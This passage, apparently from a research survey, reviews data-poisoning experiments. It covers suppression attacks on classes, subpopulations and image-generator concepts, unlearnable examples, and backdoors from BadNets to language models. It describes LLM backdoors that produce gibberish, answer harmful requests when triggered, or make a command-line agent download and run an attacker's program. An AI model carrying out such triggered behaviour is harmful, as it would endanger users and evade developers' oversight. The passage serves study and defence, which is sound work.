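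Neural networks fit the assumptions poorly. Manoj and Blum caution that their result on adversarial training does not automatically extend to deep networks, because arguments from VC dimension cannot explain how well such networks perform on new data. Kaneko calls the general bound on the number of examples loose at the scale of current language models and relies instead on the direct comparison between attacker and defender. The theorems identify the quantities that matter, such as the size of the group, the spare capacity of the model and the distance of the trigger from ordinary data, but they do not predict how many poisoned images would make a particular network lose a class or acquire a backdoor.

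## Experiments that stop a model learning a class, a group or a dataset

### Misleading a worm filter with correct labels

Some of the earliest experiments on suppression concerned computer worms, programs that copy themselves from one vulnerable machine to the next. In the mid-2000s, researchers were building systems that could learn to block a new worm without human help. Such a system sorts network traffic into a suspicious pool and an innocuous pool, and looks for strings of bytes typical of the worm. Those strings become the worm's signature, and a filter blocks traffic that matches it.

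Other researchers had already ruined worm signatures by getting harmless traffic labelled as a worm, which more careful labelling can prevent. Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) showed in *Paragraph* that an attacker can ruin signatures even when the labels are correct. The attacker writes the worm, so they can fill its early copies with features it does not need. A learner that builds its signature from everything the copies have in common will include those features. The filter then misses later copies that leave some of the features out.

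Newsome and colleagues implemented the attack against Polygraph, their own earlier signature system, and modelled the spread of a worm among a million vulnerable machines. Polygraph had a correct signature after 4,990 infections (0.5% of the machines) without the attack, but the worm reached 330,000 machines (33%) with it. The model assumed that every new signature reached every filter instantly, which favoured the defender.

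The filter's recall on the worm collapsed, but only until the attacker ran out of unneeded features to drop. The filter did not block more innocuous traffic, because a signature that requires more features cannot match more traffic. The paper also describes an attack on filters that weigh evidence from many features, as spam filters do. The damage from this attack may not wear off, and it can affect ordinary users, because the filter must either block some legitimate traffic or miss the worm completely.

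Jagielski and colleagues regard the 2006 attack as a possible precursor of backdoors. In both, a planted feature controls the output, but the 2006 attack works in reverse, since the worm gets through when the feature is missing.

### Attacks on groups within a dataset

Later work on suppressing groups builds mostly on the experiments of Jagielski and colleagues. Their attacker can add training examples but cannot see or change the existing ones, and does not know the victim model's parameters. The attacker has a separate sample of similar data. Jagielski and colleagues therefore split each dataset into three parts, with one to train the victim model, one for the attacker and one for testing.

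Some groups came from existing annotations, such as the age and race of the people in a set of photographs. Others came from a clustering algorithm, which divided the data into 100 groups of examples that a neural network represents in similar ways. The basic attack, label flipping, added examples from the chosen group to the training data, all with the same wrong label.

The experiments used four datasets: CIFAR-10 images, face photographs to classify by gender, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and census records for predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For the first three, Jagielski and colleagues attacked both a small model and a large one. The small face and review models were pretrained networks in which training could change only the last part, while in the large ones it could change every part.

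Adding 126 images, or about 0.5% of the training data, raised the error rate of the most vulnerable CIFAR-10 group by 74 percentage points. In the face data, adding 29 images to a training set of 7,000 raised one group's error rate by 50 points. The next table shows averages for the five worst-affected clustered groups in each case, with about one poisoned example for each genuine member of the group.

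| Data and model | Clean model's accuracy | Average group size | Target damage (points) | Collateral damage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small | 80.3% | 121 | 32.7 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, large | 86.3% | 181 | 61.6 | 1.3 |
| Faces, small | 84.6% | 48 | 13.2 | 0.3 |
| Faces, large | 96.3% | 38 | 38.5 | 2.9 |
| Reviews, small | 88.9% | 171 | 2.9 | −0.3 |
| Reviews, large | 91.3% | 136 | 12.9 | 0.5 |
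| Census | 83.7% | 45 | 34.3 | 1.4 |

Clean accuracy fell in most of these cases, mainly because of the collateral damage. In the large CIFAR-10 model, a group of 181 images is about 0.7% of the training data. If the group is equally common in the test data, 61.6 points of target damage lower clean accuracy by 0.4 points, while the damage to all the other images lowers it by 1.3. In the large face model, the two contributions are 0.2 and 2.9 points. A developer who knew how accurate the clean model should be might notice a loss of this size, but most of it would come from people outside the targeted group. Part of the loss may also be ordinary variation between training runs, since accuracy outside the targeted groups rose slightly in the small review model.

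The annotated groups were usually harder to damage than the clustered ones, but they show who could be harmed. In the census data, accuracy for Black women who were high school graduates fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. In the face data, accuracy fell from 100% to 60% for Latino and Middle Eastern people over 60, and by 15.2 points for white people aged 30 to 45. The figure for the older group was the same at every poisoning rate, which suggests that the test set had very few people in that group. The face model received only pixels, not age or race, so it had evidently learned features that separate these groups.

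Knowing the victim's architecture helped the attacker considerably. When Jagielski and colleagues used a different network to find the CIFAR-10 groups, target damage in the large model was only about 15 to 16 points for most groups, with at most 2 points of collateral damage. Optimising the poisoned images, instead of just changing their labels, greatly increased the damage to the small face model. The version they could run on the large model did not help.

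Attacks on a fixed list of inputs also work better when the inputs resemble each other. Jagielski and colleagues used an existing targeted attack to try to make a model misclassify 30 CIFAR-10 images. It succeeded on 13.4% of them when all 30 came from one cluster and on 7.2% when they were chosen at random from one class.

### How the defences fared

Jagielski and colleagues tried four defences against their label-flipping attacks. TRIM, which for these models is equivalent to a method called ILTM, repeatedly trains a model and discards the examples with the highest loss. SEVER discards examples that pull the model's parameters in unusual directions. Activation clustering and spectral signatures, which come from research on backdoors, use the model's internal features to search for an unusual subset of the training data. The researchers gave TRIM and SEVER the exact number of poisoned examples,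 which a real defender would not know.

Even with that advantage, TRIM and SEVER were unreliable. In the small face model, with two poisoned examples for each genuine one, TRIM eliminated the 48 points of target damage in the worst-affected group and reduced the damage from 31 points to 6 in the next, but in another group the damage rose from 24 points to 26. SEVER left 17 or 18 points in each of these three groups. On the film reviews, TRIM did not reduce target damage in the small model and reduced it by about 8 points in the large one.

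TRIM can strengthen an attack because it treats the examples that the model fits badly as poisoned. If the attack has already succeeded, the model fits the poisoned examples well and the genuine ones badly. Jagielski and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple classifier and a group of 20 genuine points, to which they added 30 poisoned ones. TRIM wrongly identified genuine points as poisoned, which made the attack stronger.

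The two backdoor defences did little better. The table shows their results on the small face model and the large review model, for the most damaged group in each dataset.

| Data | Defence | Poison found | Training data removed | Target damage before | Target damage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2 points | 18.8 points |
| Faces | Spectral signatures | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2 points | 29.0 points |
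| Reviews | Activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6 points | 47.7 points |
| Reviews | Spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6 points | 51.7 points |

Activation clustering found every poisoned face, but it also removed a quarter of the training set, and performance on the group barely recovered. Collateral damage was 3.8 points, so the defence may have harmed other people more than it helped the group. Spectral signatures removed 15% of the reviews and caught 13.3% of the poison, which is no better than deleting reviews at random. These defences depend on poisoned examples looking different from the rest, but a flipped example has no trigger and differs from an ordinary member of the group only in its label.

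### Which groups are vulnerable, and in which models

Jagielski and colleagues found large differences between groups but did not explain them. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* studied linear classifiers to look for an explanation, using attacks more efficient than label flipping. For each group, it recorded the smallest set of poisoned examples that made the classifier get at least half of the group wrong. The tests covered 12,317 groups in artificial datasets and 2,736 in the census data, excluding groups the clean model already got wrong.

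In artificial datasets whose two classes overlapped heavily, nearly every group was easy to attack. When the classes were well separated, the difficulty varied much more from group to group. In one such dataset, the amount of poison needed for the groups shown ranged from just over 5% to just under 36% of the size of the training set.

The best predictor of how hard a group was to attack was how much the loss on the clean data has to rise before a classifier gets the group wrong. The group's size and the clean model's accuracy on it did not predict the difficulty. A classifier can move its boundary past a group at the edge of the data without changing its predictions for other examples. If other examples surround the group, moving the boundary makes the classifier get some of them wrong too, and training on those examples pushes the boundary back. One group needed twice as much poison as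 another, even though the two were similar in size and distance from the boundary and both were perfectly classified.

The groups that need the least poison to attack are those a model can get wrong with little effect on its other predictions. Attacks on these groups should therefore also tend to cause the least collateral damage, which would make them harder to detect.

*Fragile Giants* extended the question to neural networks of different sizes in 1,626 poisoning experiments. The networks classified census records, online comments (as toxic or not) and photographs of celebrities (by gender). Annotations defined all the groups. With two poisoned examples for each clean one in the group, the largest models suffered 89% more target damage than the smallest on the census data, 45% more on the comments and 22% more on the photographs. With equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples, the differences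 were 82%, 27% and zero.

*Fragile Giants* proposes as an explanation that larger networks memorise more, and so can treat a small group separately from the examples around it. A small model has to use a simpler boundary, which correctly labelled neighbouring examples help hold in place. The same flexibility helps a large model handle rare cases when the data are clean.

Model size mattered most for medium-sized groups. For a group of 314 non-toxic comments annotated as being about Buddhists, target damage was 2% in the smallest language model and 82% in a larger one. In the largest groups, target damage was about the same for models of every size. In the smallest groups, average target damage was only 4% for comments and 9% for photographs, and *Fragile Giants* concludes that attacking these groups through annotations appears infeasible.

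This result appears to conflict with the finding that group size does not matter because the two papers measured different things. *Fragile Giants* gave larger groups proportionally more poison, whereas the study of linear classifiers measured how much poison each group needed. How the groups are chosen also matters. The clusters in the large face model of Jagielski and colleagues averaged only 38 members and still lost 38.5 points, probably because the network already represented their members in similar ways, which may not be true of annotated groups. In *Fragile Giants*, groups making up about 3% of the training data lost up to 80 points in the census data, where the defining features are part of the input, but only about 25 in the photographs, where the model has to infer them.

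### Suppressing a concept in an image generator

An image generator has no fixed list of classes, but an attacker can still try to stop it from learning what a word means. Shawn Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago ran the best-known experiments, presenting a tool called Nightshade in 2024. They started from the observation that generators train on billions of images, but typically only some thousands relate to any one concept. As with the groups above, the attacker has to compete only with the genuine examples of the target.

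Nightshade alters images so that they look unchanged to people, but an image generator trained on them learns to associate a word with something else. Fewer than 100 altered images were enough to control what Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used generator, produced for a chosen prompt. Clean accuracy has no direct equivalent for an image generator, but the effect spread to related concepts, and attacks on many separate concepts combined to degrade the generator's output for prompts in general. Shan and colleagues proposed the tool as a way for artists to deter companies that ignore requests not to collect their work.

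In 2025, Hanna Foerster and colleagues presented LightShed, which learns to recognise the patterns that tools such as Nightshade add to images. It detected Nightshade-treated images with 99.98% accuracy and could then remove the patterns, so artists cannot count on the protection lasting.

### Unlearnable examples and the shortcut account

Unlearnable examples extend suppression from one concept to a whole dataset. The labels stay correct, and a model trained on the slightly altered images does well on those images but little better than random guessing on ordinary ones. Many researchers in this area see the method as a way for people to protect their own data. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) calls the owner of the data the "defender" and whoever collects it without permission the "attacker", which reverses the usual roles.

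The method of Liu and colleagues reduced one common network's clean accuracy from 92.1% to 12.8% on CIFAR-10, where guessing scores 10%, and from 72.7% to 2.1% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Accuracy falls in every class, so a developer with any clean test images can see immediately that something is wrong.

The usual explanation is that the alterations create a shortcut. The altered images of each class share a faint pattern that predicts the label and is easier to learn than the shape of a cat or a ship. Once the network relies on this pattern, its training loss is low, so further training does little to make it learn anything else. Ordinary test images lack the pattern, so the network classifies them poorly.

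Liu and colleagues tested this by adding the alterations, chosen at random, to clean test images. Their network gave the label that went with the alteration 96% of the time, whatever the image showed. Several older methods produced similar results, but one designed to survive a common defence scored only 18%, so the account does not fit every method equally well. Where it does fit, the alteration acts much like a trigger, although a backdoored model can also classify images that have no trigger.

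They also argue that the alterations make deep networks behave more like linear models, which can learn only simple relationships. Their own method uses only a linear classifier to prepare the images, yet it works against deep networks. They treat being easily fooled by small, deliberate changes to a test image as a sign of linear behaviour. When half of the training data was altered, each of the eight methods they compared made the network easier to fool than training on clean data did. This evidence is indirect, since a network may be easy to fool for other reasons.

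### The mutual-information account

Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, consider the linear-shortcut explanation incomplete. If the alterations worked only as linear shortcuts, they should harm a linear classifier at least as much as a deep network. In their tests, linear classifiers trained on altered CIFAR-10 images still reached over 30% accuracy, while deep networks fell to as little as 10%. Some effective alterations also do not form patterns that a linear classifier can easily separate.

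They propose measuring the mutual information between the internal features a network computes for a clean image and those it computes for the altered version, meaning how much knowing one set of features reduces uncertainty about the other. If the mutual information is high, what the network learns from altered images should still be useful for clean ones. If it is low, what the network learns has little to do with the task.

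On clean data, the estimated mutual information was 0.71 and the network's accuracy was 94.5%. Random noise reduced these only slightly, to 0.67 and 94.1%. With nine methods of making data unlearnable, the estimates ranged from 0.50 to 0.64 and accuracy from 10% to 24%. Methods that reduced mutual information more also tended to reduce accuracy more (a rank correlation of 0.78), but there were exceptions. For example, one method left mutual information at 0.61 and accuracy at 11%, while another left them at 0.56 and 17%.

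A correlation across so few methods does not establish a cause, but Zhu and colleagues also tried reducing mutual information deliberately. When they added this aim to an older method, the network's accuracy fell from 24.2% to 15.6%. They also prove that if the features within each class roughly follow a bell-shaped distribution, an upper limit on the mutual information falls as those features cluster more tightly. Their own method, which uses this result, reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 9.95%, the lowest of the methods they compared.

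The effect also depends on the network's depth. A two-layer network scored 56% with clean data and about the same after training on either of two kinds of altered data. Those same two kinds reduced a deep network's score to 11% and 17%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that each layer can amplify a small change in the input, so the features in deeper networks move further from those produced by clean data.

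The two accounts are largely compatible. The shortcut account describes what the network learns instead of the real content, and mutual information measures how much of the real content is lost. Mutual information is hard to estimate for data with so many dimensions, although four estimators gave similar trends.

### How much of the data must change

These results all depend on altering the entire training set. Liu and colleagues varied the share of altered images in CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy stayed high until more than 80% were altered. When 60% were altered, a network trained on only the clean images reached 88.6% accuracy, and adding the altered ones made almost no difference. When 90% were altered, a network trained on all the images still reached 74.8%, about six points more than one trained on only the clean images.

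They explain this by how a network learns. At each training step, the parameters move along a weighted average of two directions: the one that most reduces the loss on the clean images, and the one that most reduces it on the altered images. Liu and colleagues measured these directions and found them nearly perpendicular, which means that a small move along one hardly affects the loss on the other. If they are exactly perpendicular, one step reduces the clean loss by approximately

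η(1 − α)‖g‖²

where η is the step size, α is the share of altered images and g is the gradient of the clean loss. With 90% of the images altered, learning from the clean ones proceeds at a tenth of the normal rate, but nothing reverses it. The sharp fall in accuracy above 80% comes from the shortage of clean images.

Label flipping works differently because it contradicts the genuine examples. Jagielski and colleagues raised the error on some groups by tens of percentage points with one mislabelled example for each genuine one. By contrast, a model trained on nine altered images for each clean one still classified three quarters of the test images correctly. Wrong labels therefore do much more harm than altered images, unless the attacker controls nearly all the data.

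When Liu and colleagues altered only one class in the training data, accuracy fell mainly for that class. Clean accuracy over all ten classes can therefore fall by only about ten points.

When someone's photographs are a tiny part of a scraped dataset, the technique will not noticeably harm the model, but the model will learn little from those photographs. Liu and colleagues estimate that 45,000 altered images improved accuracy less than 5,000 additional clean images would have. That may be enough for an owner who only wants to withhold data, but it gives a company little reason to stop collecting it.

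### Removing the alterations

A company that suspects altered data can often recover most of the lost accuracy. Zhu and colleagues tested a defence based on image compression against eight poisoning methods, including their own, and it restored accuracy to between 81% and 83% for all eight. The same treatment lowered the accuracy of a model trained on clean images from 94.5% to 82.7%, so nearly all of the remaining loss came from the compression, which blurs real detail as well as the alterations. Another defence, which uses a generative model to clean the images, restored accuracy to between 85% and 89%, compared with 89% for clean images put through the same process.

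The effect of compression depends on its strength. At a medium setting, networks trained on the altered images of Liu and colleagues reached 51% accuracy, compared with 88% for networks trained on clean images. At the strongest setting they tried, the figures were 77% and 84%.

Adversarial training, in which the network also learns to classify deliberately disturbed images correctly, is another common defence. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it restored accuracy to 79.3%, compared with 80.6% for clean data under the same training. It was less effective against the method of Zhu and colleagues, where accuracy reached only 70.6%, compared with 85.1% for clean data, when the disturbances were as large as the method's alterations to the images. Adversarial training takes much more computing power than ordinary training, which Liu and colleagues count as a partial success for the data's owner.

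To defeat the protection, Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, first train a network on the altered data until it depends on the shortcut. They then search for combinations of ordinary image changes, such as blurring and shearing, that raise the network's loss the most, because those changes are likely to destroy the shortcut. Training a new network with these changes restored CIFAR-10 accuracy to 80.0% on data protected by one well-known method, compared with 77.3% for changes chosen at random. Random changes worked better against two kinds of protection that Dang and colleagues had not used in the search.

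Such defences also suggest ways to detect altered data before anyone uses the model. Dang and colleagues note that several existing methods identify altered images by their unusually low training loss, because a network fits the shortcut easily. TRIM does the opposite and looks for unusually high loss. Zhu and colleagues mention earlier work that detects suspicious datasets with very simple networks. Such a test could miss some altered data, because they also found kinds that are no easier to separate than clean data.

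These weaknesses can be good or bad, depending on who uses the technique. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious person could use unlearnable examples to damage a legitimate model, and they suggest the same defences as the remedy.

### Pretrained models

Most tests of unlearnable examples train a network from scratch. In practice, developers commonly fine-tune a network already trained on a large general dataset. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Priors Backfire* that starting from a pretrained network greatly weakens the effect of unlearnable examples. The table shows accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images for the same type of network, trained on altered data either from scratch or after pretraining on the ImageNet photographs. With clean training data, the pretrained network reached 84.1%.

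| Method used to alter the data | Trained from scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Error-Minimizing Noise | 16.4% | 61.8% |
| Transferable Unlearnable Examples | 10.7% | 82.7% |
| Robust Error-Minimizing Noise | 15.2% | 74.5% |
| Linear Separable Perturbation | 13.5% | 54.2% |
| Game Unlearnable Example | 13.3% | 23.2% |
| Universal Perturbation Generator | 41.3% | 65.7% |
| BAIT, the reply of Li and colleagues | 10.2% | 14.4% |

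The Transferable Unlearnable Examples method lost almost all its effect, while Game Unlearnable Example kept most of its effect on this network but failed on some others. Li and colleagues attribute the resistance to pretraining, which gives the network useful features for recognising objects from the start, so the shortcut is no longer so much easier to learn than the real content. The resistance gradually disappeared as they replaced the pretrained layers with random ones.

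Developers often freeze part of a pretrained network, keeping its parameters fixed during fine-tuning. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) compared how altered training data affects a network when different layers are frozen. With the first two of four blocks of layers frozen, accuracy on clean images after training ranged from 43% to 79% across five methods of altering the data. With the last two frozen, it ranged from 12% to 43%. The researchers' explanation is that the early layers, having learned from natural images, filter out patterns that do not look like natural content, so freezing them reduces the alterations' influence on the rest of the network.

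An owner could respond by preparing the alterations with a pretrained network, but this only partly helps. Li and colleagues adapted three older methods to do this, and a pretrained network still reached between 56% and 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues found that alterations prepared for one set of pretrained parameters work less well against others, and an owner usually cannot know which set a developer will use. They propose alterations that resemble meaningful image content in the network's early layers, and report that these remain effective even when a developer freezes those layers.

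Li and colleagues responded with BAIT, which trains the alteration to steer images towards wrong classes, overriding what the pretrained network detects in them. BAIT kept accuracy on CIFAR-10 between 14% and 22% for four pretrained networks. The effect was weaker on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 21% to 28%, compared with 56% to 64% for clean data. Most compression settings did little to restore accuracy, but the strongest raised it to 68% on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues present BAIT as a way to protect personal data, but acknowledge that others could use it as an attack.

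## Experiments that install a hidden trigger

### BadNets

The first experiments with backdoors in neural networks came from a concern about outsourced training. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) tested whether a dishonest provider could return a network that passed the customer's accuracy check but misclassified inputs carrying a trigger.

Gu and colleagues began with a network that reads handwritten digits. They added copies of some training images, each with the trigger and a false label, and trained the network on the enlarged set. In 90 versions of the attack, one for every pair of a true digit and a false one, the error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an ordinary network's. The backdoored networks gave the attacker's label to at least 99.9% of triggered images. In some runs, the researchers also had to adjust the training settings, which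 a cloud provider can do but an outsider who only contributes data cannot.

They then attacked a network that finds traffic signs in road photographs and sorts them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The backdoor was meant to make the network classify stop signs as speed-limit signs. The table gives the results for three triggers, labelled A to C.

| Network | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs classified as speed-limit signs |
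|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Trigger A | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Trigger B | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Trigger C | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues report that clean accuracy fell by less than 1%, which is true of triggers A and C, but it fell by 2.9 points with trigger B. Accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell with all three triggers, and by 12 points with trigger B. A customer who checked per-class recall would have had reason to question at least one of these networks, though a backdoor can in principle leave every class unaffected. Each row describes a single network, so chance may explain some of the variation.

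Gu and colleagues contrasted their attack with an earlier one on collaborative training, in which poisoning 10% of the data made a network misclassify a chosen class 99% of the time. The earlier attack was effectively a suppression attack, though it wasn't called one. Gu and colleagues expected a validation set to expose it, because the network's poor performance would show before anyone used the network.

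### Why clean accuracy can survive

Flipped labels reduce clean accuracy because they contradict the correctly labelled examples. A trigger avoids this conflict. Gu and colleagues checked that the triggers for their digit network never occurred in ordinary digit images, so no clean image contradicted the attacker's rule. The network could fit both the rule and the clean data, provided it could learn the rule.

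Gu and colleagues found evidence inside the networks that supports this explanation. The digit networks appeared to have first-layer filters that only recognised the trigger. In the traffic-sign networks, three groups of neurons in a later layer became active only when the trigger was present, while the other neurons behaved the same with or without it.

This separation has limits. In the digit experiment, the error rate on clean images rose with the share of poisoned images, which is consistent with the theoretical bounds on excessive poisoning.

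### Wrong labels and correct labels

In the BadNets attack, most poisoned images have visibly wrong labels, so a person who looks at them will probably notice. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, showed that a person can find some of them by checking only a few hundred images. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly each label fitted its image. About 20 of the 300 worst-fitting images were poisoned, whereas a random sample of 300 would contain fewer than one on average.

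An attacker can avoid wrong labels by adding the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, the one the attacker wants the model to output. Turner and colleagues found that this alone does not work. Even with the trigger on a quarter of the target class's images, the attack succeeded on more than half of the triggered test images from other classes for only one target class. The network can already learn to label a picture of a bird "bird" from the picture itself, so learning the trigger does little to reduce the loss. The attack became effective once they made the poisoned images harder for a network to recognise, while keeping them recognisable to people.

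Text classifiers follow the same pattern. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, adapted four existing attacks so that every label stayed correct, and tested them on film reviews and hate speech with four types of model. They describe clean-label attacks as harder to carry out than attacks with wrong labels, but harder to discover by reading the data. A reader would notice an abusive message labelled "no hate speech", but would have no reason to question that label on a harmless message. They raised success rates by choosing more carefully which texts to poison. Compared with choosing texts at random, this reduced clean accuracy little or not at all. The unpoisoned models had clean accuracy between 81% and 93%. The method required access to the training data and a substitute model to guide the choice.

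Attacks that keep the correct labels have therefore usually needed extra computation or knowledge, or succeeded less often. *HalluProbe* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that process images and text, still describes clean-label backdoors as generally weaker but stealthier. The gap may be narrowing, at least for images. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) developed a clean-label attack that needs no substitute model. On CIFAR-10, they altered 20 of the 50,000 training images (0.04%), and the trained network then assigned up to 95.7% of triggered images to the attacker's class. On a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, poisoning 0.4% of the training images gave a success rate of over 83% without lowering clean accuracy.

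*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), reports that data filtering stops many attacks that use wrong labels and a fixed visible mark. Attacks with correct labels get past filters that look for a mismatch between an image and its label, but the poisoned images still have something in common, and other detection methods look for that.

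### A near-constant number of documents

Language models learn from far more data than image classifiers, most of it from the public web. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of that data, such as 0.1%. At that rate, an attacker would need 260 million poisoned tokens (words or parts of words) for a model trained on 260 billion, which few outsiders could supply.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether an attacker needs that much. They trained models with 0.6, 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. The largest model therefore saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They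 also trained the two smaller models on half and double the standard amount. They trained each configuration three times with each of 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this by comparing the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and they counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 for every model size by the end of training, while 100 documents did not produce a working backdoor. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model at the standard ratio and 0.00016% for the largest.

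A second set of experiments used a different behaviour, switching from English to German. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point, with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. The share of triggered responses that changed language depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, but the model needed more examples to learn the behaviour when many of them fell in the same batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to take a certain number of training steps on poisoned data, and packing the examples into fewer batches leaves fewer such steps.

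In a third set of experiments, researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed to install this behavior. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's public service gave similar results.

Without the trigger, the models in the first set wrote coherent text, though coherence is a weaker check than a benchmark score. In the other two sets, "clean accuracy", the share of untriggered prompts on which the model does not show the backdoor behaviour, stayed high. The Llama models fine-tuned on poisoned data also scored about as well on standard benchmarks as models fine-tuned without poison.

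### A backdoor in a command-line agent

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later stages that turn a language model into a product, which Souly and colleagues had not tested. The models were agents that operate a computer by writing commands for it to run. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could replace that program at any time without changing the model again.

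Hu and colleagues trained three models with the Qwen3 architecture, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then put each model through three stages of clean post-training: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. They repeated the whole process three times for each model size and type of poison.

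The researchers tested two kinds of trigger, rare strings and ordinary strings. The attacker has to place a rare string where the agent will read it, while an ordinary string can turn up in the user's own request. For each of about 1,000 triggered prompts, the researchers sampled 32 responses and counted the prompt as a success if at least one contained the attacker's command. The table shows the share of prompts counted as successes and the share of individual responses that contained the command, both measured after all post-training.

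| Trigger | Parameters | Prompts with at least one success in 32 responses | Lowest and highest of three runs | Successful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary string | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary string | 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% | 0.4% |
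| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% | 1.8% |

The paper's headline figure of roughly 92% applies to the largest model, the ordinary string and 32 attempts. In a single response to such a prompt, the agent would produce the command about half the time. Hu and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger over many turns and users, and the attacker needs only one success. This argument is reasonable for an ordinary string that keeps appearing in a company's requests, but the measure overstates the danger of a single encounter.

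The rare string's successes were concentrated in relatively few prompts. If every prompt had the same chance of success, a rate of 1.8% per response would give at least one success in 32 responses for roughly 40% of prompts, but only 10.5% of prompts had one.

All three models were trained on the same data, so the differences between them come from model size or chance. Average success rose with size for both triggers, and Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. The trend is somewhat uncertain because results varied between runs. With the ordinary string, the smallest model's best run did better than the middle model's worst. The largest model was clearly ahead with the ordinary string, but not with the rare one.

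The figures in the table come from poisoned documents written as ordinary prose. Documents that imitated conversations with an agent were much less effective. With these, the largest model reached 3.2% for the ordinary string and 0.0% for the rare one, again counting any success in 32 responses. The more effective documents are also harder to filter out of training data, because ordinary prose has no conversation format for a filter to recognise.

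The backdoor rarely appeared without its trigger. The post-trained models never produced the attacker's command on 300 ordinary command-line requests, and they produced it in at most 0.06% of responses to the rare-string prompts with the trigger removed. Models trained without poison never produced it, even when the trigger was present. The evidence is weaker for the ordinary string, because Hu and colleagues did not report results for the same requests with that trigger removed. The 300 requests they used resembled the post-training data, which included over 40,000 examples from the same source.

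Performance on clean inputs did not reveal the poisoning either. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model. After post-training, the poisoned prose-trained models of that size chose the correct first word of a command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the unpoisoned model, and wrote the exact reference command 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9%.

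### What clean training removes

A backdoor can survive further training on clean data, though in a weaker form. Gu and colleagues tested a mild form of such training by adapting their backdoored American traffic-sign network to Swedish signs. They retrained only the final layers, which left the trigger detector in the earlier layers intact. On clean images, the adapted network had an accuracy of 74.9%, slightly higher than the 72.7% of a network adapted from one without a backdoor. When the trigger was present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other network.

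*Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports 180 runs that poisoned three types of network, using photographs of flowers and CIFAR-10 images. With several combinations of network and trigger, the network gave the attacker's label to more than 60% of triggered images from other classes. The models scored about the same on poisoned and clean validation data, so accuracy did not reveal the poisoning. Retraining for a few epochs on a smaller, clean dataset removed most of the effect without reducing accuracy, although one network still gave the attacker's label to almost 20% of images with one of the triggers.

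In language models, the backdoors have mostly lasted longer. Souly and colleagues continued to train their language-switching models on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the attack's success rate fell slowly. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data, but they did not try to explain why because they had tested only three mixtures. They also cite earlier studies in which backdoors survived fine-tuning and preference training, and in which larger models kept them more often.

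Clean training at first strengthened the backdoors that Hu and colleagues installed, so testing only the pretrained model could have greatly underestimated the danger. In the largest model, the ordinary string worked on an average of 30.2% of prompts after pretraining, though the three runs ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%. The average was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The pretrained model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and gives commands. Once clean examples had taught it that format, it applied the poisoned rule when using the format. With the rare string, the average rose from 0.4% to 13.1% after supervised fine-tuning and ended at 10.5%.

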